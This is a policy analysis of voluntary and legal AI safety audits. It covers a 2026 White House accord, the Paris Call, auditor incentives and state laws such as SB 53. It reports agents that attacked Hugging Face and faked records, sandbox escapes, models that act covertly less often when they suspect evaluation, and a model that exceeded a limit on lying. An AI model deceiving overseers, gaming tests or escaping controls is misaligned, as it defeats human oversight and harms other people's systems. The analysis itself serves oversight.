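Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* criticises the accord's wording. Its author negotiated agreements for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which can impose conditions on foreign investments that threaten national security. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In the accord, the companies "believe" that each company "should" implement the four layers. The author argues that a government lawyer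 would strike out both words because nobody could show that a company had broken such a promise. The only thing the companies say they "will" do is meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

This criticism is mostly right, but the accord ends more firmly than it begins. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the companies declare near the end that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not anyone requires it. A company that never hired an auditor would clearly have broken that commitment, but it would be much harder to show that an auditor was not independent enough, because the four points do not define independence.

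Trump called the accord "morally binding". The White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

### The deadlines set in December

On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies and set the first deadlines. CNA (2026) reports them from the White House's statement, which lists SpaceX in place of xAI.

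| Deadline | What the companies agreed to | What outsiders could confirm | What they could not confirm without access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | That the company has announced a team | Whether managers listen to it |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | That there is a contract, if the company or the auditor says so | What the auditor may examine, and what it finds |
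| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for implementing controls, including on unexpected access to systems | The announcement and its contents | Whether the controls work |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | The standards, if the company publishes them | Whether the company meets them |
| 31 January 2027 | "Will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | That the company reports a meeting | What the committee learned and decided |

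The announcement is the only one of the five commitments that outsiders can check without relying on a company to volunteer information, because it has to be public. It is also modest, since the companies agreed in September to ensure that their models would not access systems in unintended ways, but by the end of December they only have to announce a process for putting the controls in place.

The commitment to hold a board meeting has the weakest wording. A company that aimed to hold the meeting in January but held it in April would still have met the commitment. The weak wording is odd, because a company has more control over when its directors meet than over almost anything else on the list.

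The September text refers to "unintended" access. The December statement refers to "unexpected" access, which may be only a loose paraphrase. An auditor would need to know which word applies, because if a company knows that one test run in a thousand ends with an agent outside its sandbox, the next escape is unintended but not unexpected.

The companies had 28 days between the meeting and the first deadline, which is enough time to sign a contract with an auditor but hardly enough to complete an audit. None of the reported deadlines applies to the delivery of the auditors' findings. Even if all six companies meet every deadline, the public may therefore learn nothing new about their agents between November and February.

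Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news outlet Semafor's judgement that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding accord. That seems fair, because the deadlines make it possible to say that a company is late, which nobody could say in September. There is still no penalty for lateness, although the government could embarrass a late company by naming it. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the new Super Intelligence Force, an interagency group that Trump announced on 4 October, is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days. Counted from the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027, the day after the last deadline, which would make it a convenient place to name late companies.

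### The Paris Call

The Paris Call of 9 November goes further than the accord in two ways. Developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. The accord's four points don't include a commitment to publish anything.

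The Paris text is weaker on outside evaluation. In the copy published by the Government of the Netherlands, developers support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then again "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that gives outsiders no access today could argue that this is its existing practice. The signatories also commit to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, under those authorities' oversight, though this commitment would be much stronger in a country that had such standards.

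The lists of signatories probably conflict because of confusion between who attended and who signed. The Élysée published the text on the evening of the meeting. According to *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* ("AI risks"), a German news agency report that cites the French presidency, six states signed, the same six as on the Canadian list. It also names eight countries whose leaders joined the host, France. Those eight and France are the nine countries on the Dutch list, which include Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

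Global News also counted Japan among the endorsers, but Minoru Kihara, Japan's chief cabinet secretary, said the country had decided not to sign because it did not want to prejudge any particular approach at this stage, according to the Arabic-language outlet El Balad. Six states is therefore the better count for the day of the meeting, although others could still sign. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counts the same six states and ten companies. She adds that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part although the United States did not sign, that the document sets no shared limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak.

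### A standard to audit against

Auditors compare what a company does with what it ought to do, so they need a written standard. When METR and Redwood reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring in the summer, they estimated its coverage at 75% to 94%, but nobody could say whether that was a pass because there was no standard for how much was enough. Under a 95% requirement, the monitoring would clearly have failed.

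A usable standard for agents might require that no agent in training can open a connection outside an approved list, that monitoring covers at least 99% of sessions, and that a person reviews serious alerts within an hour. An auditor could check each requirement and report the result as a number, but could not measure "robust internal controls", the phrase used in the accord.

The accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method, as Business Standard notes. Instead, the companies plan to develop standards at their regular meetings. They understand the technology better than anyone, but each has an interest in a standard that it already meets. "Best practices" may also be undemanding in a young industry. On SaferAI's scale, the best provisions of twelve companies combined would score only 51%.

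Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body. A body independent of the developers could prevent each company from defining success for itself and would make the results of different audits comparable. Its independence would depend on who paid for it and who chose its board. If the six companies ran it, it would probably produce much the same rules as their meetings, but without any of their engineers it might write unworkable rules.

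### Access to models, logs and staff

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, promotes audits of AI developers but does not sell them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) describes an audit as a rigorous outside check of a developer's claims and practices, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. It proposes four "AI Assurance Levels". The lowest involves a time-limited audit, and the highest involves continuous verification that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor.

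These levels would make announcements much easier to interpret. "An independent auditor has reviewed our controls" could mean a week of reading documents chosen by the company or a year of unrestricted access. If companies stated the level of assurance, customers could tell which without reading the contract.

To check the claim that monitoring covers at least 99% of training sessions, an auditor needs a complete list of sessions from a source that the monitoring team does not control, such as the system that allocates computing time. The auditor then draws a random sample and looks up each session in the monitoring records. If the monitor misses 1% of sessions, a sample of 300 will include at least one missed session about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If the company chooses the 300 sessions, finding no gaps is only weak evidence of coverage.

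Logs alone aren't sufficient, so the auditor would also want to run the models, to see whether an agent can leave its sandbox if it tries, and to interview staff without their managers present. An engineer may know that colleagues routinely switch off a monitor when it slows an experiment, which may not be written down anywhere. This access also creates risks, since thieves could target an auditor who has copies of model weights or security plans. A sensible arrangement would have auditors work on the company's premises and machines but let them choose what to examine.

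### Evaluators who stay

Anthropic has committed, without waiting for its rivals, to accepting the embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed in "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

An embedded evaluator is much more likely than a visiting auditor to be present when a company's monitoring has a gap. If a gap opens at a random time and closes 30 days later, an auditor who visits for one week a year has only about a 10% chance of being there during it (37 / 365). Four separate week-long visits raise the chance to about 41%. An embedded evaluator is there throughout and can also see whether the company fixes the problem.

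The disadvantage of embedding evaluators is that they may grow too close to the people they evaluate. Someone who has lunch with the safety team every day for two years may come to see its compromises as reasonable or hesitate to embarrass friends. American law addresses a similar problem in financial auditing by requiring the lead partner on a listed company's audit to change after five years. AI companies could rotate embedded evaluators in the same way, although few people have the necessary skills.

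The three-week monitoring pilot at OpenAI is the closest thing so far to the accord's external audit. It showed that outsiders can find real weaknesses, which undercuts Trump's argument, reported by Duball, that it is very hard for somebody to come in and understand such complex models. But OpenAI could redact the public summary, and it kept a similar right when it announced access for more research groups in November. METR also had access to developers' internal models in its earlier pilot with four companies.

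Other outside work, such as the tests of auto mode that Anthropic commissioned, covers one product rather than the company's controls as a whole. The companies have therefore adopted only parts of an audit, mostly by giving auditors access, and have made less progress on publishing results. An outsider should at least be able to read what the auditor examined, what the company refused to show, which requirements the company failed, and whether it removed anything important from the report. A company can usually publish this much without revealing how to defeat its defences.

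### When the company chooses and pays

Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of 1 a year from Alder, the hypothetical developer from earlier, and hopes to keep the contract for five more years. If it reports a serious failure, there is a 60% chance that Alder will replace it. Reporting the failure therefore costs the auditor an average of 3 in lost profit (0.6 × 5).

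If someone repeats 10% of all audits, and an auditor caught giving a false pass loses business worth 10, a false pass costs the auditor only 1 on average, so leniency is still more profitable. Honesty would become more profitable only if more than 30% of audits were repeated. If an independent body assigned the auditor and paid a fixed fee whatever the findings, the auditor would lose no income by being honest, and even a small chance of being caught would favour honesty.

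The problem is worse for auditors of leading AI developers because they have so few possible clients. A large accounting firm with hundreds of clients can survive losing one, but an auditor that works for three of the six signatories would lose a third of its clients if one left.

Refusing payment removes only part of an auditor's conflict of interest. METR and Redwood took no money from OpenAI for their investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but they still depended on the company for access. An organisation whose research and reputation depend on such access has a reason not to offend the company that grants it. Nothing in the two reports suggests that the researchers softened their findings, and both contained facts that embarrassed OpenAI. The pressure may instead affect what evaluators agree to exclude from an investigation before it begins.

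### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when auditors no longer depend on the firms they inspect. In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, plants with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly audit by an accredited outside firm. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

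The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants. They randomly assigned 233 of the plants to a new system for two years and left the rest under the old one. Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent teams later repeated the measurements at some plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

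Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit on particulates, the fine dust and soot in factory smoke, but the independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied.

Under the new system, plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest reduction that came mostly from the plants that had been polluting the most. This is the more important result for AI, since auditing developers is meant to make their agents safer as well as to make their reports more accurate.

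Passing one of the old audits was weak evidence that a plant complied with the particulate limit. In a hypothetical group of 100 plants, 41 comply, 59 do not, and 7 fail the audit. If those 7 really are over the limit, 93 plants pass, including 52 that should have failed. Passing then raises the chance that a plant complies only from 41% to 44%. If the new system prevented 80% of those false passes, about 51 plants would pass, and roughly 80% of them would comply.

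### How far the result carries over

The experiment is strong evidence that letting companies choose and pay their own auditors can ruin an audit, even with a legal duty, a numerical limit and a regulator, none of which the accord has. A reader who knows only that an AI company has hired an "independent" auditor should therefore be cautious.

AI auditors may give false passes less often than the auditors in Gujarat did. The Gujarat audits were routine and cheap, and hardly anybody read them. Journalists and rival researchers will read the first audits of OpenAI or Anthropic closely, and a false pass followed by a public breach could ruin the auditor. Groups such as METR also have a purpose beyond earning fees.

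AI audits are also harder to repeat than emissions tests. A second team can put a probe into the same chimney and expect a similar reading. But an AI developer may have changed its models, monitoring software and network rules before a second team arrives, so a different result doesn't necessarily mean the first auditor was careless or dishonest. For a repeat check to be fair, the first auditor would have to preserve logs and test settings.

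Random assignment is possible with 473 plants and a pool of competent auditors, but harder with six companies and perhaps a handful of qualified organisations. The companies could still pay into a common fund and let an outside body assign the auditors. If that body repeated one of the six audits each year, each audit would have about a 17% chance of being checked. Six companies are far too few for a reliable experiment, but this arrangement would remove the most obvious source of pressure on the auditors.

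Duflo and colleagues also changed several things at once, so comparing the two systems does not show how much each change contributed. An AI company that adopted only the central payment and still chose its own auditor might not get the same benefit. And the plants that cut their emissions had reason to fear the regulator who received the reports. Under the accord, the reports go to a committee of the company's own board, so more truthful audits might have less effect on the company's conduct.

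### What evaluators doubt about their own tests

Even an honest auditor with full access can run only a limited number of tests. If 3,000 attempts to make an agent leave its sandbox all fail, the usual 95% upper limit on the escape rate is about 0.1% (3 / 3,000). At that rate, a million similar sessions would produce about 1,000 escapes. The limit also applies only if the tests resemble real use, which is hard to guarantee when users and agents keep finding new things to try.

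Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025), researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the researchers also found that models act covertly less often when they believe someone is evaluating them, so the rate may have fallen partly because the model became better at spotting tests.

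Apollo met the same difficulty before the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo found no flagrant misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model's output often included remarks that it was probably being tested. Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Apollo deserves credit for not simply reporting a pass, which might have been harder for an auditor with a contract to deliver a verdict by a fixed date.

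This doubt affects some parts of an audit much more than others. An auditor can check with some confidence that a network rule blocks all outside connections, because the rule works whether or not the agent thinks it is in a test. It is much harder to establish that the agent would not look for a way around the rule. The accord's auditors are supposed to assess controls, monitoring and detection, which are mostly easier to check. But those controls include monitoring the "alignment" of models, and a clean result there deserves much less trust. Records of ordinary internal use can help, because an agent doing routine work has less reason to suspect a test.

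### The case for voluntary auditing

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees the accord as a promising form of self-regulation. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it a positive step in many ways but notes that it leaves questions open. Under this model, companies choose their own auditors, and the government does not license those auditors. The Federal Trade Commission could still punish a company that breaks its public promise.

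There are good arguments for this approach. Nobody yet knows the best way to audit an AI developer, and a licensing system might approve a few firms and keep their methods in place for years. Voluntary audits can also begin quickly. The first deadlines come 93 days after the signing, while Congress has not agreed on a law. Duball reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, considers earlier congressional proposals obsolete because the technology has changed and consensus has been hard to reach. A law that took three years to pass might regulate models no longer in use.

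The companies make a similar case. According to The Western Journal, Zuckerberg wrote that the commitment to controls and several layers of audits should give people more confidence that each lab's technology will work as intended. He also told reporters that the accord was a start and not the only thing the companies would ever do. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said there was no conflict between innovation and safety.

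Huang's claim is too strong, because the extra monitoring that OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face attack takes computation that the company could otherwise use for research or customers. Zuckerberg's argument is better, but it depends on audit results being published. A confidential report to a board committee may improve a company's controls, but it gives the public no reason for confidence beyond the company's word that the audit took place.

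Letting companies choose their auditors produces useful competition only if someone can compare the results. Large customers could do this if each company published its auditor's name, the scope of the work and the requirements it failed. A careful developer would then gain from a demanding audit, because a careless rival could not pass the same one. If the reports stay secret, customers cannot tell a demanding auditor from an easy one, so a company has little reason to choose a demanding auditor over one that is cheaper and more lenient.

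Relying on the Federal Trade Commission has a similar weakness. The commission would first have to learn that a company had broken its promise, and vague wording such as "robust" and "should" would make the breach hard to prove. According to Duball, Trump did not name the commission among the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

Critics of the accord and of the Paris Call doubt that voluntary measures can work. Alex Pascal, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he didn't object to the content of the Paris text, but that it would never work without regulators to follow up. Both probably go too far, since the pilot at OpenAI found weaknesses that the company says it fixed, and no law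 required the pilot or the fixes. But OpenAI agreed to the pilot just after its agents had attacked another company, when it badly needed to restore trust. A company that had no recent incident to answer for, but had a demanding auditor and a profitable launch approaching, would have much less reason to renew its audit contract.

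## When a voluntary commitment becomes a legal duty

The White House accord carries no penalty, but state law has already made some of the signatories' other promises binding. A legislature can do this without writing detailed safety rules, by requiring companies to publish safety frameworks and penalising those that don't follow their own. Suppose Alder's framework promises that a person will review every serious alert about its agents within an hour. Missing that deadline would otherwise be at most embarrassing, but under such a law a court can fine Alder for it, even though no statute sets a one-hour limit.

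### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties apply only to large developers, defined as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including their affiliates' revenue.

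SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework on ten subjects. These include capability thresholds, the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using its models internally, such as a model getting around oversight. The framework concerns only catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. An agent that deletes a customer's database falls far below that level of harm. Anthropic could therefore make auto mode the default in Claude Code without breaching SB 53, unless its own framework promised otherwise.

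The developer must also publish a report on each new model by the time it deploys the model. The report must summarize the developer's risk assessments and any outside evaluators' role in them. A three-week delay like Google's with Gemini 2.5 Pro could now be illegal if the model is large enough. Google's argument that the release was experimental might still help, because a release made primarily to develop or evaluate a model doesn't count as deployment under the statute. But it would be hard to argue that this was the main purpose of releasing a model the general public is using.

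A company has 30 days after making a material change to its framework to publish the new version and its reasons, so it may be following rules that outsiders have not yet seen. It can redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Few of the agent incidents of 2026 clearly qualify. Three of the four definitions of a critical safety incident require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception must happen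 outside a test designed to elicit it, and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had faked parts of some records, so California could perhaps argue that they meet the fourth definition. The breach of the Australian Medicare portal would be harder to fit under any of the four.

Even a prompt report might not have warned the victims, because these reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the public will get a yearly summary without company names.

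SB 53 also bars developers from silencing or punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report and inform directors about reports every quarter. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. These protections cover only staff who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

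Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) lists a section on independent audits in the August 2025 draft, but the final law has no such section. According to a California Legislature bill analysis (2025), amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million.

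### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Within days of GPT-5.3-Codex's release on 5 February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) treats the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, although the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI had apparently released it without the misalignment safeguards its framework required at that level.

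According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, OpenAI replied that the ambiguous wording required these safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods. The company said that the model had not shown such autonomy in indirect tests and that its internal experts agreed. But it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

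The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, didn't find the text ambiguous.

OpenAI assumed the worse case on cyber capability, where it lacked proof, but not on autonomy, where it also lacked a definitive test. The two decisions could be consistent, since the indirect tests may have given it good reason to think that autonomy was low. But the explanation would be more convincing if OpenAI had put the condition about autonomy in the framework before it had a model to release.

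Good faith may not protect OpenAI if a court agrees with the Midas Project about the wording. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. It has no such exception for a company that fails to follow its framework, although good faith could make the violation less severe and so reduce the fine.

OpenAI had classed the model as dangerous without being sure that it was, which is what a careful developer should do. If a judgment against the company attaches legal duties to that caution, the next developer may wait for proof before classing a model as dangerous.

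California's attorney general could have settled the question by suing. In February, his office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Without an official finding, the allegation remained a dispute about the wording.

OpenAI would pay little in fines even if it were found in violation. A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million, the maximum fine for one violation, about every ten and a half minutes. If delaying a release by a week would cost the company $10 million, and releasing on time carries a 50% chance of the maximum fine, releasing on time saves it $9.5 million on average. Such a company probably worries more about publicity and the documents a lawsuit might expose than about the fine.

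### Other states and the European Union

The final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows SB 53 closely, but it requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version on 27 March 2026, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services can issue rules. California's Office of Emergency Services has much narrower powers under SB 53, so New York may find it easier than California to raise the standard without a new law.

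Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that neither California's law nor New York's requires such audits.

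The 2025 versions of two California bills dealt with the people who would do such checks. SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits over injury or damage. AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors and let people report misconduct by those auditors. Neither version would have required a developer to have its safety framework audited.

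The EU's AI Act sets duties of its own. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A company can use the EU's code of practice to show that it complies, but the duties apply even if it doesn't sign the code. The duties took effect in August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model.

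| Law or bill | Main duty | Who checks | Maximum penalty for a developer | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | Attorney general, without routine inspections | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish and follow a detailed framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | State office that receives the reports; attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
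| Illinois SB 315 | Publish and follow a framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours; yearly audit | Auditor hired by the company; attorney general | $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | Disclosure statement 1 January 2027; framework and audits 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 (2025 text) | None; developers could seek certification | Private bodies designated by the attorney general | None for staying out | Proposal |
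| California AB 1405 (2025 text) | Auditors join a state register | State agency | None; the duties fall on auditors | Proposal |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | European Commission | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |

For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum European fine is $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. A fine of that size could exceed the profit from an early release. But the Commission has had these powers for only a few months and may impose much smaller fines.

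### A possible federal override

A federal law could displace all three state laws. SB 53, by its own terms, doesn't apply where federal law overrides it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) shows that this possibility was already being discussed when Hochul signed the first version of New York's law. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the department would have to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law.

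Congress could override the states directly, but it had not agreed on an AI law when the six companies signed the accord. At the July signing in Illinois, Pritzker blamed special interests for the lack of a federal law, the Daily Herald reported.

Congress could override state laws without weakening the rules. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law instead of its own if the federal law requires equivalent incident reporting and equally strict independent audits. If Congress overrode the states without adopting such requirements, the companies' frameworks would become voluntary again in the United States, and the audits due in 2028 might never begin.

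### Broken promises as deception

Older consumer law can also apply to a safety promise. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. The commission generally has to show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their decisions, but it doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive.

A claim about a product fits this test best. If Alder tells customers that its agent can't leave a sandbox, and Alder's own tests show that it can, customers have relied on a false statement about what they bought. OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power for safety research fits less well, because few people would have chosen ChatGPT for that reason. A promise about the future is harder to challenge than a statement of fact. If a company sincerely intended to pause training and later announced that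 it had changed its mind, it has not obviously deceived anyone, but it probably has if it secretly kept training during an announced pause.

The commission's case against Facebook shows how such a promise can become a legal duty. In 2011, the commission accused the company of breaking its privacy promises. Facebook settled without a fine, but the settlement led to a binding order, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion for violating it.

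A commission official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, so the attack can't have been the original reason. The commission has not publicly accused any company of breaking a safety promise. An inquiry can end without a case, so this one isn't evidence that a company broke the law.

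State officials also scrutinize companies' safety claims. In an August letter to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and other states complained that the company had not confirmed that its "secure and isolated" test environment was in fact secure or isolated. In June, the Florida Attorney General's Office (2026) filed a *Complaint* against OpenAI and Altman that opens by disputing a statement from the company's page on parental controls.

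Anthropic's stock market listing exposes it to another risk, because investors can sue over materially misleading statements. But American courts often dismiss claims over vague optimism, so a company takes much less risk by saying "we take safety seriously" than by stating a percentage or a date.

### Whether the laws reward smaller promises

If the state can fine a company only for breaking its own promises, the company has a reason to make fewer of them. SB 53 limits this by requiring a framework on all ten subjects, but it doesn't specify how strict the framework must be. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for what companies disclose and only requires them to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

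Specific promises carry the most legal risk. If SB 53 had been in force when xAI released a coding model that exceeded its framework's numerical limit on lying, a prosecutor would have had a much easier case than one that depended on interpreting OpenAI's wording about autonomy. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to leave numbers out of its framework.

Suppose Alder promises to monitor 99% of its agents' sessions and expects to fall short one year in five. If it pays $1 million each time, the promise costs it an average of $200,000 a year. Promising to monitor sessions "as appropriate" costs it almost nothing. A large developer probably wouldn't rewrite its framework to save $200,000, but it might to avoid a $1.5 billion fine. Raising California's fines without setting a minimum standard could therefore make the problem worse. The European fines have less of this effect because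 a company can't remove a duty in the AI Act by deleting a sentence from its own framework.

The history of the frameworks doesn't show that SB 53 has weakened them. Google DeepMind and OpenAI added their clauses about rivals in February and April 2025, months before the governor signed the law. Anthropic removed its promise to pause in February 2026, soon after the law took effect, but mainly cited what its competitors might do. Legal advice may have played a part, but there is no public evidence that it did.

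SB 53 also makes some commitments harder to weaken, because a company must publish the weaker framework and justify the change. Critics can then object to specific provisions, although a frank explanation such as "our competitors do less" would apparently satisfy the statute. New York could use its rulemaking power to require more precise frameworks. A legislature could also set a few minimum requirements, such as the share of agent sessions a company must monitor, and leave the rest to the companies.

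### A duty without an inspector

SB 53 makes it more costly for a company to break a promise but gives California no routine way to find out when one has been broken. The state sends no inspectors, and companies write their own reports. According to the attorney general's office, even subpoenas produced little in California's investigation of OpenAI's agents.

The whistleblower protections could nevertheless make discovery much more likely. Suppose 20 employees know that a company is ignoring its framework, and each independently has a 3% chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is about 46%. If legal protection doubles each person's chance to 6%, it rises to about 71%. In practice, colleagues influence one another, so a team that has accepted a shortcut may report nothing. Employees also can't report a gap that nobody inside the company has noticed, as happened with the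 Medicare breach for almost two months.

Illinois comes closer to solving the verification problem. Its auditors get access to everything they reasonably need, including unredacted documents. They must assess the company's internal controls and describe any material deviation from the law's requirements, which include following the framework. The company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

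But the company still chooses and pays its auditor, as under the accord. The company can also forbid auditors from copying documents or taking notes, which makes their work harder to check. Even the copy it must send to the attorney general can contain redactions. A company with an undemanding framework could also easily pass the audit.

Until the Illinois audits begin in 2028, state officials who want to know whether a developer follows its framework will depend mainly on employees, subpoenas and the developer's own reports. The European Commission can already test a model itself, but a test won't necessarily reveal whether company staff switched off a monitor during training. To find that out, the Commission would have to ask for the company's internal records and be able to tell whether they were complete.
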